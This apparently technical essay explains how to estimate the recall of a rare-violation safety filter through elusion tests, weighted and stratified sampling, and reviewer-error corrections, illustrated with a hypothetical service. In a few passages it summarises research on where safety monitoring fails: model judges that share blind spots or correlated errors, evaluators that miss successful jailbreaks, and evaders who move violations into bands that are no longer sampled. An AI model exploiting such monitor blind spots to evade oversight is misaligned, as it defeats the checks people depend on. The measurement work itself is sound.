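Lawyers call the second part of this design an elusion test. When one side in a lawsuit has to hand over all relevant documents from a large collection, it checks its search by reading a random sample of the documents it plans to leave out. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant, which m ÷ n estimates. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, says elusion tests are supplementing or even replacing older methods, partly because simple random samples become so burdensome when relevant documents are rare.

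For example, after two companies in a patent dispute over a neck-worn fan disagreed bitterly about emails, a court-appointed special master worked with them on an order that required elusion testing. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, the discard pile (or "null set") included both documents that matched no search term and documents that matched but that a reviewer had judged irrelevant. The equivalent for a layered filter is everything the system let through, whichever stage cleared it. According to the decision on FindLaw, the null set contained 590,706 documents, and a sample of 2,397 included two relevant ones. That rate implies about 490 missed documents in the whole null set, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60 to 1,800.

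Elusion can be low even when recall is poor. The invented service has an elusion rate of 0.002%, but a filter that never flagged anything would have a rate of only 0.01% and a recall of zero. The developer therefore also needs an accurate value for F. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that reviewing an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classified.

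The second estimator also overstates recall on average, a bias that Webber (2012) analysed for document searches in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*. The estimated number of misses, U × m ÷ n, is right on average, but underestimating misses raises recall more than overestimating them by the same amount lowers it. If the invented service estimates 0 misses instead of 200, its estimated recall rises by 20 points. If it estimates 400, its estimated recall falls by only 13.

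In Webber's example, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and leaves 3,000 relevant documents among 100,000 others. True recall is 25%, but with random samples of 100 documents from each group, the average estimate is 31%. The bias is negligible in large samples with plenty of relevant documents, but not when the sample contains few misses. With 10,000 reviews of unflagged traffic at the invented service, the estimate would be 100% if reviewers found no miss, 44% if they found one and 29% if they found two. It could never be 80%, and it would average about 90%. Webber points out that people who assess their own search have a perverse incentive to take a smaller sample, because it improves their chance of reporting perfect recall.

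A simple random sample of all traffic avoids this bias as long as it contains at least one violation, because the violations in it are a random sample of all violations.

### What the reviews cost

To find 100 violations at a prevalence of 0.01%, the invented service would have to review about 1,000,000 random conversations. At one minute each, this would keep eight people busy for a year. They would find about 80 flagged violations and 20 misses, and the 95% margin of error would be

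±1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = ±0.078,

or about ±8 percentage points. With 100,000 reviews the margin would be about ±25 points. With 10,000, there is a 37% chance that the sample would contain no violations at all.

Physicists at BES III, a detector in Beijing, had the same problem. *Trigger efficiencies at BES III* (2010) explains that random events would be ideal for measuring efficiency, but that very few remain once physicists select the kind they want to study. The team instead used events that an independent trigger had selected.

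Reviewing all flagged conversations, as the second design does, saves only about a fifth of the work. It removes the uncertainty about the 800 flagged violations, but most of the error comes from the 20 misses. The developer would still need to review about 800,000 unflagged conversations to get the margin down to ±8 points.

A developer with a smaller budget will probably find no misses, and it can then use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that n random reviews find no misses is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so with 95% confidence the rate is no higher than that. Suppose the invented service reviews 10,000 unflagged conversations and finds no violations, as it would 82% of the time. The rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would be about 3,000 misses among all unflagged conversations. Recall could therefore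 be as low as 800 ÷ 3,800, or 21%.

The rule applies only to the population that the sample came from. *FOMO* (2021), a paper on legal document review, uses the same calculation for topics. If a topic appears in none of 100,000 relevant documents that a search found, it could still make up about 0.003% of such documents. The paper then applies that rate to the relevant documents that the search missed, and concludes that they are unlikely to contain any topic that the found ones lack. This works if the missed documents resemble the found ones, but Blair and Maron's search for the "accident" gives some reason to doubt that they do.

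Showing that recall is at least 70% would take far more reviews. The filter catches 800 violations, so at 70% recall it would miss about 343, or one in 29,000 unflagged conversations. By the rule of three, the developer would have to review about 87,000 unflagged conversations without finding a single miss. This filter actually misses 200 violations, so 87,000 reviews would turn up 1.7 misses on average, and the filter would fail the test about five times out of six even though its recall is 80%.

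The developer can design a test that tolerates some misses, but such a test needs more reviews. With about 850,000 reviews, the developer could find up to 20 misses and still support a recall of 70%, and this filter would pass about four times out of five. The developer should choose the number of reviews in advance, since Webber warns that sampling until the interval looks satisfactory can bias the estimate.

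These numbers are easy to misjudge, as legal document review shows. A random sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion within two percentage points at 95% confidence, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules* describes an "odd fixation" on that number. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that the quoted margin doesn't apply to recall. It argues that the margin for recall is several times larger with samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents, so they may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success. At the invented service, finding no misses in 2,400 unflagged items would still be consistent with about 12,500 misses and a recall of 6%.

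### Dividing the reviews between flagged and unflagged items

If the developer can't review every flagged item, it has to decide how many items of each kind to sample. Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, for Yahoo Mail classifiers that sort messages into categories such as travel and invoices. They wanted to estimate precision and recall to within five percentage points using as few human labels as possible. Their paper includes a table of invented data to illustrate a simple random sample of 5,000 emails.

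| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the category | 138 | 108 |
| Does not belong | 22 | 4,732 |

Precision is 86.3% ± 5.3 points and recall is 56.1% ± 6.2 points. Both margins are too wide, even though the problem is much easier here than for the invented service. About 5% of the emails belong to the category, which is roughly 500 times the prevalence in the invented service.

Shang and colleagues proposed drawing separate random samples of flagged and unflagged emails, with more of the flagged ones than their share of traffic. Let k be the ratio of flagged to unflagged emails in the traffic, here 0.033. The sample then contains k × s flagged emails for each unflagged one, where s is the oversampling ratio. They proved that, for a fixed number of labels, the variance of estimated recall is smallest when

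s = (1 ÷ k) × √(odds among unflagged ÷ odds among flagged).

The odds are p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the share of that group's emails that belong to the category. In the example, the best s is 1.82, which means drawing about 284 flagged emails instead of 160.

Oversampling flagged emails barely improves the recall estimate. By Shang and colleagues' formula, the margin is ±4.8 points both at s = 1.82 and at s = 1, where there is no oversampling. Almost all of the improvement from ±6.2 points comes from taking the share of flagged emails from the logs instead of estimating it from the sample. A developer with a simple random sample can get the same improvement by putting the sample's two violation rates into the Begg and Greenes formula. Oversampling mainly helps precision, whose margin narrows from ±5.3 to ±4.0 points. Shang and colleagues recommend it in general for this reason, and because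 increasing s beyond the best value for recall makes recall only slightly less certain.

They also calculated how many labels three production classifiers would need to meet the five-point target. The two with rare categories needed 4,717 and 4,605 labels. The other, which flagged almost a third of all emails, needed 447.

For the invented service, the formula gives an s of about 20, but flagged conversations are so rare that reviewers would still see only one for every 98 unflagged ones. Of 100,000 reviews, about 99,000 would go to unflagged conversations, and reviewers would find about two misses. That is too few for the formula to be reliable, because it depends on a normal approximation that requires at least 5 or 10 items in each cell of the table. Finding 5 to 10 misses would take 250,000 to 500,000 unflagged reviews.

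Webber gives a simpler guideline, in which 20% of the reviews go to retrieved documents and 80% to the rest. In simulations with 5,000 reviews and searches of varying quality that each retrieved a tenth of the collection, this split gave intervals close to the narrowest possible. It also makes the estimate of precision less accurate. The best split depends on precision and recall, which the developer doesn't know before sampling, so Shang and colleagues used results from tests before launch.

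### Choosing a confidence interval

Developers must also choose how to calculate the interval around a recall estimate. Webber compared nine methods by drawing samples from simulated searches with known recall and counting how often each method's 95% interval contained the true value. The table gives his results for six of the methods in simulated legal searches of large collections with few relevant documents.

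| Method | Intervals containing true recall | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Simple binomial | 70% | 13 points |
| Normal approximation | 86% | 23 points |
| Normal, adding one to each count | 90% | 27 points |
| Koopman's ratio method | 95% | 27 points |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 95% | 28 points |
| Beta-binomial, half prior | 95% | 28 points |

The simple binomial method gave the ±8 points above. It suits a simple random sample of all traffic, but its intervals were far too narrow in Webber's simulations, which sampled retrieved and unretrieved documents at different rates. The normal approximation allows for the two rates but assumes that errors are symmetrical. If reviewers find no misses, it gives a recall of 100% ± 0. One team in a 2009 search competition had an estimated recall of 78%, and the normal approximation gave an upper limit of 107%.

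Webber recommends the beta-binomial method. It starts from a weak assumption about how many relevant documents each group contains, equivalent to having already seen half a relevant document and half an irrelevant one, then updates it with the sample. A computer draws 40,000 plausible pairs of totals of relevant documents for the two groups, calculates recall for each pair, and takes the middle 95% as the interval. For the 2009 team, the interval was 45% to 93%, which extends much further below the estimate than above it. Koopman's method and the Jeffreys version did equally well on large collections, but when the sample was a large part of a small collection, Koopman's intervals were too wide and the Jeffreys intervals too narrow.

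If the invented service found no misses in 10,000 reviews of unflagged traffic, the beta-binomial method would put recall between about 24% and 100%, much the same range as the rule of three gives. Webber's simulations don't cover prevalence this low. The lowest they included was 0.3%, thirty times that of the invented service. He suggests that evaluators simulate their own conditions to check how a method performs, and a developer would have good reason to do so before relying on any of the nine methods.

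## Sampling suspicious items more often and weighting the result

At the invented service, 150 of the 200 misses are among the 50,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores, which make up 0.5% of the unflagged traffic. Almost all of a simple random sample would come from the other 99.5%. The developer can review the high-scoring conversations at a much higher rate than the rest, as long as every conversation has some chance of review and the developer corrects for the unequal review rates afterwards.

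### Weighting by inclusion probability

The correction is to count each reviewed item as the inverse of its inclusion probability. If the developer reviews one in ten conversations from some group, each violation it finds there counts as ten. With π for an item's inclusion probability, the estimate is

number of violations ≈ sum of 1 ÷ π over the violations found.

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952. A violation that has probability π of being sampled adds 1 ÷ π to the sum if it is sampled and 0 otherwise, so on average it adds exactly 1. This is true for any probabilities above zero, so if the developer sets them using a bad score, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

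For recall, the developer weights both halves of the ratio:

recall ≈ (sum of 1 ÷ π over flagged violations) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ π over all violations found).

Each sum is unbiased, but their ratio can have the upward bias that Webber analysed.

The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, from 1943, is for samples drawn one item at a time with replacement, so that the same item can come up twice. If there are n draws and an item has probability p of being the one drawn each time, then

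number of violations ≈ (1 ÷ n) × sum of 1 ÷ p over the draws that produced a violation.

The two estimators nearly agree when n × p is small for every item, because π is then close to n × p. They can differ when a few items have very large chances of being selected. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, which describes how YouTube measures rule-breaking videos, Liu warns about this because the most popular videos can account for a significant fraction of all views.

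The stratified version is the easiest to use. The developer sorts conversations into bands by score and draws a simple random sample within each band. If a band contains N unflagged conversations and reviewers find m misses in a sample of n, then

number of misses ≈ sum of N × m ÷ n over the bands.

Every reviewed conversation in a band has the same weight, N ÷ n. With only one band, the estimate is the same as the one in the elusion test.

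### The invented service with 15,000 reviews

Suppose the developer reviews every flagged conversation, 5,000 of the 50,000 with the next-highest scores (the upper band), and 5,000 of the remaining 9,945,000 (the lower band).

| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Weight | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 800 | 800 |
| Upper band | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10 | about 15 | about 150 |
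| Lower band | 9,945,000 | 5,000 | 1,989 | almost always 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall from 15,000 reviews is 800 ÷ 950, or 84%, which is close to the true recall of 80%. But the number of misses in the lower band is still very uncertain. By the rule of three, finding no misses in 5,000 reviews of that band is consistent with up to about 5,970 misses there, so recall could be as low as 800 ÷ 6,920, or about 12%.

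About one sample in 40 would contain a miss from the lower band. That conversation would count as 1,989 misses and lower the recall estimate to 800 ÷ 2,939, or about 27%. The estimated number of misses is still unbiased, since 150 plus a fortieth of 1,989 is about 200. But any one sample would put the lower band's misses at either 0 or at least 1,989, when the true number is 50.

The usual formula for the margin of error understates the uncertainty when reviewers find no violations in the lower band. It treats that band's miss rate as exactly zero, with no uncertainty, and gives a recall of 84% ± 7 points. It puts the standard error of the estimated number of misses at about 39, when the true figure is about 320. Liu found the same effect in a small simulation with 1,000 reviews. When the low-risk group contained no violations, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small. Weighted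 sampling makes this more likely because it assigns fewer reviews to low-risk groups. For YouTube, Liu preferred a stratified Wilson interval, which in effect adds a small allowance to the counts in each band. In a simulation resembling YouTube's data, the normal approximation performed poorly until there were about 100,000 reviews.

### Three conditions

Weighting removes the bias only if every item has a non-zero chance of review, the developer records that chance, and nobody reduces the weights afterwards.

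An item that can never be sampled adds nothing to the estimate. If the developer dropped the lower band to save 5,000 reviews, its estimate would still be about 84%, and most months nobody would notice a difference. But the estimate would stay at 84% even if reviewers read all 50,000 conversations in the upper band, whereas more reviews in the lower band would eventually bring it down to the correct figure of 80%. Estimated recall is too high when possible misses are left out and too low when flagged items are left out. Items can be excluded by accident, for instance if the sampling system skips those that have no score yet. Pinterest's system, which Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content*, gives such items a typical score, such as the day's median, so that new content can still be drawn.

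Without a logged chance, the developer can't calculate the weights. If it simply counted the violations found, it would estimate recall at 800 ÷ 815, or 98%. The logged chance can also be wrong. Suppose that, because of a backlog, reviewers finish only half of the upper band's sample and find 7 or 8 misses. With the planned weight of 10, the developer would estimate 75 misses and a recall of 91%. The weight should be 20, because each reviewed conversation now represents twice as many conversations as planned. Liu recommends basing each band's weight on the number of items actually reviewed, which corrects the error if the missing reviews are typical of their band. If violations take longer to review than harmless items, no weighting will help, and the developer has to wait until nearly all the reviews are finished.

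Analysts sometimes cut, or clip, very large weights so that a single item can't dominate the result. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PINSIEVE*, do this with another Pinterest system, which looks for one type of low-quality content. Simple models settle the easy cases. A model that reads images and text scores the rest, lets the low-scoring items pass and sends the others to people. People normally review everything they are sent, but only a sample of the passed items. The system logs each item's audit probability, q, and gives it a weight of 1 ÷ q. The estimated miss rate is

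(weighted low-quality items among those passed) ÷ (weighted low-quality items among all those reviewed).

In production, the system passed 42% of the items it scored, about twice as many as its predecessor, with an estimated miss rate of 13.18%. Recall is one minus the miss rate, so the estimated recall was about 87%, but only on the items that the simple models had left unsettled.

Gao and colleagues use the logged probabilities but clip extreme weights, and they don't discuss the resulting bias. By default, people review the items that didn't pass, so the largest weights belong to passed items, and a low-quality item that passed is a miss. Clipping should therefore make the estimated miss rate too low on average and the estimated recall too high. The unweighted figures they calculate as a second check are biased in the same direction.

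At the invented service, a cap of 100 would make the estimate much steadier. Finding a miss in the lower band would reduce estimated recall to 76%, which is closer to the truth than the 27% estimated without the cap. But the lower band would contribute only 2.5 misses on average instead of 50, so the estimate would, on average, leave out nearly all of the misses there. A developer that wants a stable monthly figure may accept this, but it should publish both the cap and the unclipped estimate.

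### How much a score can save

Liu derives the best sampling rates for a given number of reviews. When violations are rare, an item's chance of review should be roughly proportional to the square root of the violation rate at its score. The equivalent rule for a stratified sample is

reviews in a band ∝ N × √(p × (1 − p)),

where p is the share of violations in the band. Misses are about 600 times as common in the invented service's upper band as in its lower band, so the upper band's sampling rate should be about 24 times as high. The design above made it 199 times as high. The best way to divide 10,000 reviews of unflagged traffic is about 1,100 in the upper band and 8,900 in the lower. Most of the reviews go where reviewers will find almost nothing, because that band is so large that a tiny error in its miss rate means hundreds of misses.

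Estimating recall with a margin of ±8 points takes about 800,000 random reviews of unflagged traffic. Even with two bands and the best division, it still takes about 250,000, nearly all of them because 50 of the 200 misses have low scores. If all 200 were in the upper band, about 4,000 reviews there would be enough, but the developer couldn't know this without checking the lower band.

A score therefore helps only to the extent that missed violations have higher scores than other items. The filter's own score is weak here because a miss is by definition a violation that the filter scored too low. A different, stronger model might rank some of those violations higher. The developer can use any model for this without introducing bias, since the score only determines how often each item is sampled.

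*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) tested this approach on CivilComments, a collection of news-site comments already labelled for toxicity by people. The researchers made up a filter that deleted comments containing any of ten keywords. About 100,000 of the 1.7 million comments were toxic, and the filter caught a third of those. The researchers then hid the labels and counted how many they would need to reveal to estimate, to within a fifth of its value, the share of toxic comments among those the filter had let through. That share was 4.1%, and an estimate this close would put recall between 29% and 38%.

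Random sampling needed 2,247 labels. The researchers reduced this to about 940 by using RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on a separate part of the data, to sort the comments into eight bands of equal size. With perfect knowledge of where to put the boundaries and how to divide the labels among the bands, they would have needed 353. Using the model saved more than half of the labels, but misses in this test were about 2,000 times as common as at the invented service.

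### The accuracy indicator in the Digital Services Act

Wei and colleagues did this work because the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish reports on their content moderation at least once a year. Under Article 15(1)(e), these reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of any automated tools. The Act doesn't define accuracy. If a platform measured it as the share of all decisions that are correct, the keyword filter would score nearly 95% despite missing two-thirds of the toxic comments.

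Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and recall instead, and they connect each measure to a right that the Act is meant to balance. Removing a harmless post interferes with freedom of expression, and precision measures how often that happens. Missing an illegal hateful post fails to protect people from discrimination, and recall measures how often posts are missed. A single combined figure would hide how the platform had balanced the two rights.

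A platform would still have to decide what counts as a violation, which could be illegal content or anything that breaks its own rules. It would also have to choose which content to measure, and Wei and colleagues suggest either everything visible on the platform or everything users have reported. Measuring recall on reported content would be cheaper, but it would leave out violations nobody reported, and the filter may well miss those too.

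To show that recall reporting is practical, the researchers estimated what share of personal attacks moderators had removed in six Reddit communities. They sorted up to 100,000 visible comments from each community into eight bands and labelled 50 comments per band. The estimates ranged from 10% in a politics forum to 84% in a legal advice forum. These are upper bounds because the researchers assumed that every removed comment was a personal attack, as records of removed comments were incomplete. The legal forum's moderators remove many comments for being off topic. If only one in ten of its removed comments had been an attack, recall there would be about 34%.

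The interval for that forum, 81% to 86%, also looks too narrow. The estimate that 1.5% of its visible comments were attacks comes from six attacks among 400 labelled comments. The paper reports a margin of 0.25 points on that rate, but its variance formula gives at least 1.1 points. With the wider margin, the upper bound on recall could be anywhere from about 74% to 95%. The study shows that a small team can produce such an estimate, but 400 labels are not enough to make it precise, even when violations are hundreds of times as common as at the invented service.

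Reporting practice has been slow to improve. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a former data scientist on a company's trust and safety team, calls the information that platforms have published under this provision "essentially meaningless". He says that large platforms already use measures such as precision and recall internally. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates, including a section on automated tools and indicators of accuracy. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first reports in the new format from eight large platforms and found that all had problems, to varying degrees, with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. Even a perfectly completed template would reveal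 little about recall unless the platform also explained how it chose the items for review.

### Daily weighted samples at Pinterest

Pinterest's daily prevalence sample shows how weighted sampling works at scale. According to Dobi and colleagues, each item has a sampling weight of

views^ν × (score^γ + ε),

where the score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect the sample. The small constant ε keeps the weight above zero even if the score is tiny. An item's draw probability, p, is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The estimate of prevalence is a Hansen–Hurwitz ratio:

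prevalence ≈ (sum of views ÷ p over sampled violations) ÷ (sum of views ÷ p over all sampled items).

The system can draw the sample without holding the whole population in memory. For each item, it generates a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U) ÷ weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with large weights tend to get small results, so they enter the sample more often. The system also stores the cut-off for entering the sample, which analysts can later use to calculate each item's approximate inclusion probability.

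In three policy areas, this produced 6 to 11 times as many violations per sample as drawing items by views alone. But uneven weights reduce precision, so Pinterest also tracks an effective sample size. This is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. By this measure, the invented service's 10,000 reviews of unflagged traffic are worth about 5,050 equally weighted ones. The formula does not account for where the violations are, so Pinterest reports it together with the share of violations in the sample and the width of the interval.

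Dobi and colleagues also report a simulation in which score-based sampling gave much narrower intervals than sampling by views, but that result depends on a generous assumption about how well the scores separate violations from harmless items. Violations scored 0.8 on average and harmless items 0.2. Under the simulated distributions, only about one violation in 6,000 would score below 0.2, compared with more than half of the harmless items. At the invented service, one violation in 20 is in the lowest-scoring band, and a simulation with that feature would have shown a much smaller gain.

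The language model that labels the sampled items follows instructions that policy experts have reviewed. Before Pinterest launches a measure, the model must meet a minimum standard on items that experts have labelled. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample, and the team repeats the expert comparison with new items. In these tests, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy. That may not be good enough for very rare violations, where false alarms could outnumber true cases even if the model's false alarm rate is low.

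To test the weighting, Pinterest's team calculates prevalence with both the old and the new scores when it replaces the scoring model. The two estimates should agree within sampling error, because the score should affect only the width of the interval. When violations are very rare, daily intervals are wide and a few heavily weighted items can swing the result. The team then takes larger samples, stratifies, or combines a week of daily data.

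Such a system can sample only content that someone has viewed, so its estimate leaves out violations that a filter removed before anyone saw them. To calculate recall, a developer would have to add those violations to the estimate.

*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a second Pinterest paper, reuses these labels to avoid further reviews. It divides content into score bands and estimates the share of each band that belongs to a category. For any group of users, it then multiplies these shares by the group's views in each band. Score-based sampling is important here because sampling by views alone put about 80% of the sample in the lowest tenth of the score range. Sampling by both views and score put at least 7% in every band. In about 300 checks against direct labelling, the method's 95% interval contained the directly measured value 92% of the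 time.

The invented service could estimate misses for a single country this way only by assuming that conversations with the same score are equally likely to be violations everywhere. Xu and colleagues say that this assumption fails for some divisions of their data. For instance, AI-generated images may be more common in art than in home decoration at the same score. The method is also doubtful for judging a filter that uses the same score. In one experiment, Pinterest hid items that scored above a threshold. Direct labelling put the fall in prevalence at 19% in one category and 24% in another, while the score-based method put it at 27% and 36%. The score-based method overstated the filter's effect in both categories, though the differences could be due to chance.

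### Choosing reviews as results come in

The best division of reviews depends on how many misses each band contains, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Adaptive methods use the labels collected so far to choose what to review next, and they can still give an unbiased estimate. Suppose the developer draws one conversation at a time, and every conversation has a non-zero, logged chance of being picked on each draw. A draw that finds a violation counts as 1 ÷ p, where p is the chance that conversation had of being picked on that draw. Any other draw counts as zero. The expected value of each draw is then the true number of violations, whatever the earlier labels were. The average over all draws is therefore an unbiased estimate of that number, provided the developer fixed the number of draws beforehand.

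Wei and colleagues first labelled 50 comments in each band as a pilot, then estimated how variable each band was and divided the remaining labels accordingly. They also added one imaginary toxic comment and one imaginary harmless comment to each pilot, so that no band would appear to have zero variability.

This would not help the invented service. Eight equal bands of its unflagged conversations would each contain about 1.25 million. Even if all 200 misses were in the top band, 50 pilot reviews there would have less than a 1% chance of finding one. The pilots would almost certainly find no misses in any band, so the imaginary items would make the bands look identical and the developer would divide its remaining reviews equally, which is no better than a simple random sample. When Wei and colleagues simulated lower prevalences, larger pilots helped, but adding bands did not, because it left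 fewer labels in each. A small band just below the threshold would suit the invented service better than eight equal ones.

Pooling the pilot labels with the later ones can also introduce a slight bias. If the pilot finds no misses in a band, that band gets few further reviews and its low estimate stands, whereas a band with unusually many misses gets more reviews, which correct its estimate. On average, the estimated miss rate is therefore too low and the estimated recall too high. The developer can avoid this by calculating the final estimate from the later labels alone, but this wastes the pilot labels.

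A system that learns from its own past samples can fail more seriously. Liu points out that if no violations have been found in a score band so far, a simple calculation sets its violation rate to zero and the system never samples it again. The developer then cannot discover the mistake. The danger is greater when people are trying to evade the filter, because successful evasion moves violations into bands the system no longer samples.

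Liu proposes drawing a fixed share of the sample, between 10% and 50%, at random and using the scores only to choose the rest. No item's weight can then exceed 2 to 10 times what it would be in a simple random sample of the same size, depending on that share. This limits the weights without the bias that clipping causes, but it doesn't make rare misses easier to find. If the invented service drew 1,000 of its 10,000 reviews at random, those 1,000 would include a miss from the lower band in about one in 200 samples, and that miss could count as up to 10,000 misses.

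Labels collected for training need to be treated separately, because the items most useful for training are rarely typical. When Gao and colleagues retrained their model mainly on its known errors, it missed 72% of the low-quality items in a test where the lowest-scoring half of items passed without review, compared with 16% for a model retrained on a random selection. They chose training items partly because their scores were uncertain, but measured the miss rate using weights from the logged audit probabilities.

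## When the reference review is wrong

The calculations so far assume that every reference label is correct, but reviewers make mistakes, and the effect on recall depends on the kind of mistake. Some errors are random, as when a tired reviewer misjudges a conversation they would get right the next morning. Careful reviewers may also reach different verdicts because the policy is unclear or changed between two batches. And reviewers may share a blind spot with the classifier, for instance if neither recognises a dangerous request written in unfamiliar slang. Asking several people reduces random error but doesn't correct a blind spot that all of them share.

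### False alarms when violations are rare

Suppose the reviewers at the invented service recognise 95% of violations and clear 99.9% of harmless conversations. If they reviewed all 10,000,000 conversations, they would report the following:

| | Real violations recognised | Harmless conversations called violations | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 760 | 4 | 764 |
| Not flagged | 190 | 9,995 | 10,185 |

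Estimated recall would be 764 ÷ 10,949, or 7%, when true recall is 80%. The reviewers' false alarms cause this error. Nearly all harmless conversations are unflagged, so nearly every false alarm is counted as a violation the classifier missed. Overlooked violations alone would leave the estimate at 80% (760 ÷ 950), because reviewers overlook 5% of both the flagged and the unflagged violations.

Sampling doesn't help. In the weighted design with 15,000 reviews, these reviewers would report about five false misses in the lower band, and each would count as 1,989 misses. The average result would again be about 7%.

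These reviewers are right about 99.9% of conversations, so checking their overall accuracy would reveal nothing wrong. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, discourages relying on overall agreement for this reason. Its guidance on diagnostic tests describes two hypothetical tests that each agree with a comparison method on 96.5% of 572 patients, but one agrees on 98% of the patients the comparison method calls positive and the other on only 68%.

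Language models that act as reviewers, usually called judges, can wrongly flag far more than one in 1,000 safe responses. For *SARSteer* (2025), people checked 500 verdicts by a model judge and found that it had called 43 of 314 safe responses unsafe and 3 of 186 unsafe responses safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,442 human-verified labels and found that the judges significantly overstated how often attacks on language models succeeded. Both studies used responses to deliberate attacks. A judge would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic, but at a prevalence of 0.01% it would be usable alone only if it raised very few.

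### A second review of every positive

The simplest fix is to have a second reviewer judge every conversation that the first called a violation, and to count only those that both call violations. This adds about 11,000 reviews if the first reviewer judged all traffic, and fewer than 800 if it judged only the 15,000-review sample.

If a second reviewer has the same error rates but errs independently, both reviewers confirm 722 of the flagged violations and about 180 of the misses. The false alarms fall from 9,999 to about 10. Estimated recall is 722 ÷ 912, or 79%.

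That result depends heavily on the second reviewer's errors being independent of the first's. If the second reviewer repeats one in 100 of the first reviewer's false alarms, estimated recall is 72%. If the second reviewer repeats one in ten, estimated recall is 38%. The developer can reduce the risk of repeated errors by hiding the first reviewer's verdicts from the second and mixing in some conversations that the first reviewer cleared.

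Some errors will recur even if the same judge is run again. In all 43 false alarms in *SARSteer*, the response began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous. A second run would probably repeat most of these mistakes.

Using a different model as a second judge may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges labelled how one statement relates to another in 1,000 items. Their errors were correlated, so the panel was worth only about two independent votes. Choosing a second judge from another company may help somewhat, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among models from the same developer. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that model judges share training data and methods, so we can't assume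 their errors are independent. Using better models may increase the correlation, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve.

A human second reviewer is therefore the safer choice, and an affordable one, because only the positives need a second look.

### Violations that the reviewers overlook too

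Rechecking only the first reviewer's positives can't recover a violation that the reviewer cleared. This matters most when reviewers tend to overlook the same violations as the filter. Suppose the filter flags 800 of 1,000 violations. Reviewers recognise all 800 but only 100 of the 200 that the filter missed, and they raise no false alarms. Estimated recall is then 800 ÷ 900, or 89%, when true recall is 80%. The reviewers could agree perfectly with each other and still make these errors.

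When a language model checks a cheaper classifier, the two seem likely to share blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared small, cheap "decision models" with language models on rubric grading. Even at high effort, the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so passing cases from that model to them gained little. The study didn't establish whether the cause was shared training, a literal reading of the rubric, or conventions that the human graders had never written down. Grading isn't safety review, but a safety filter checked by a language model has the same arrangement.

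Accuracy also varies by subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automated evaluator with human labels on 600 attempts to get harmful answers out of language models. The evaluator missed 23.6% of the successful attempts overall, 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. The labellers were experienced in attacking models but were not experts in these subjects, so they may have made errors too, including some that the evaluator shared.

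Agarwal and colleagues point out that such failures are silent. If the automated system, the second review and the audit all misread a policy in the same way, the measured quality goes up and the corrections that might have contradicted it go down. They suggest using confirmed user reports to calculate a ceiling:

recall ≤ T ÷ (T + (1 − δ) × C),

where T is the number of violations caught, C is the number of misses confirmed after a user report, and δ is the largest plausible share of those confirmations that are mistaken. With 60 confirmed reports and a δ of 10%, the ceiling for the invented service would be 800 ÷ 854, or 94%. The reports come from outside the measurement process, but the platform's own reviewers still decide which ones to confirm, so a shared blind spot can loosen the ceiling too.

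### Re-checking only the disagreements

A developer with a few expensive experts might send them only the conversations where the filter and the ordinary reviewers disagree. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution, and it biases the result even if the experts are never wrong.

Suppose the ordinary reviewers recognise only 70% of violations, whether flagged or not, and raise no false alarms. They find 560 of the 800 flagged violations and 140 of the 200 misses, so estimated recall is 560 ÷ 700, or 80%, which is correct. The experts then review the cases where the filter and the reviewers disagree, and restore the 240 flagged violations that the reviewers overlooked. They never see the 60 violations that both the filter and the reviewers missed, because the two verdicts agree. Estimated recall rises to 800 ÷ 940, or 85%, so correcting 240 labels has made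 the estimate less accurate.

The FDA's guidance gives a medical example with 220 people, 51 of whom have the disease. A new test detects 44 of them, a sensitivity of 86%. The researchers compare it with an older, imperfect test and use a definitive test to settle the nine disagreements. But the older test also missed six of the seven people the new test missed, so only one of the seven gets the definitive test. After the revision, the new test appears to have detected 45 of 46, or 98%, and its agreement with the comparison rises from 95.9% to 99.5%. A coin flip in place of the definitive test would also have improved agreement, because re-checking only the disagreements can only turn them into agreements.

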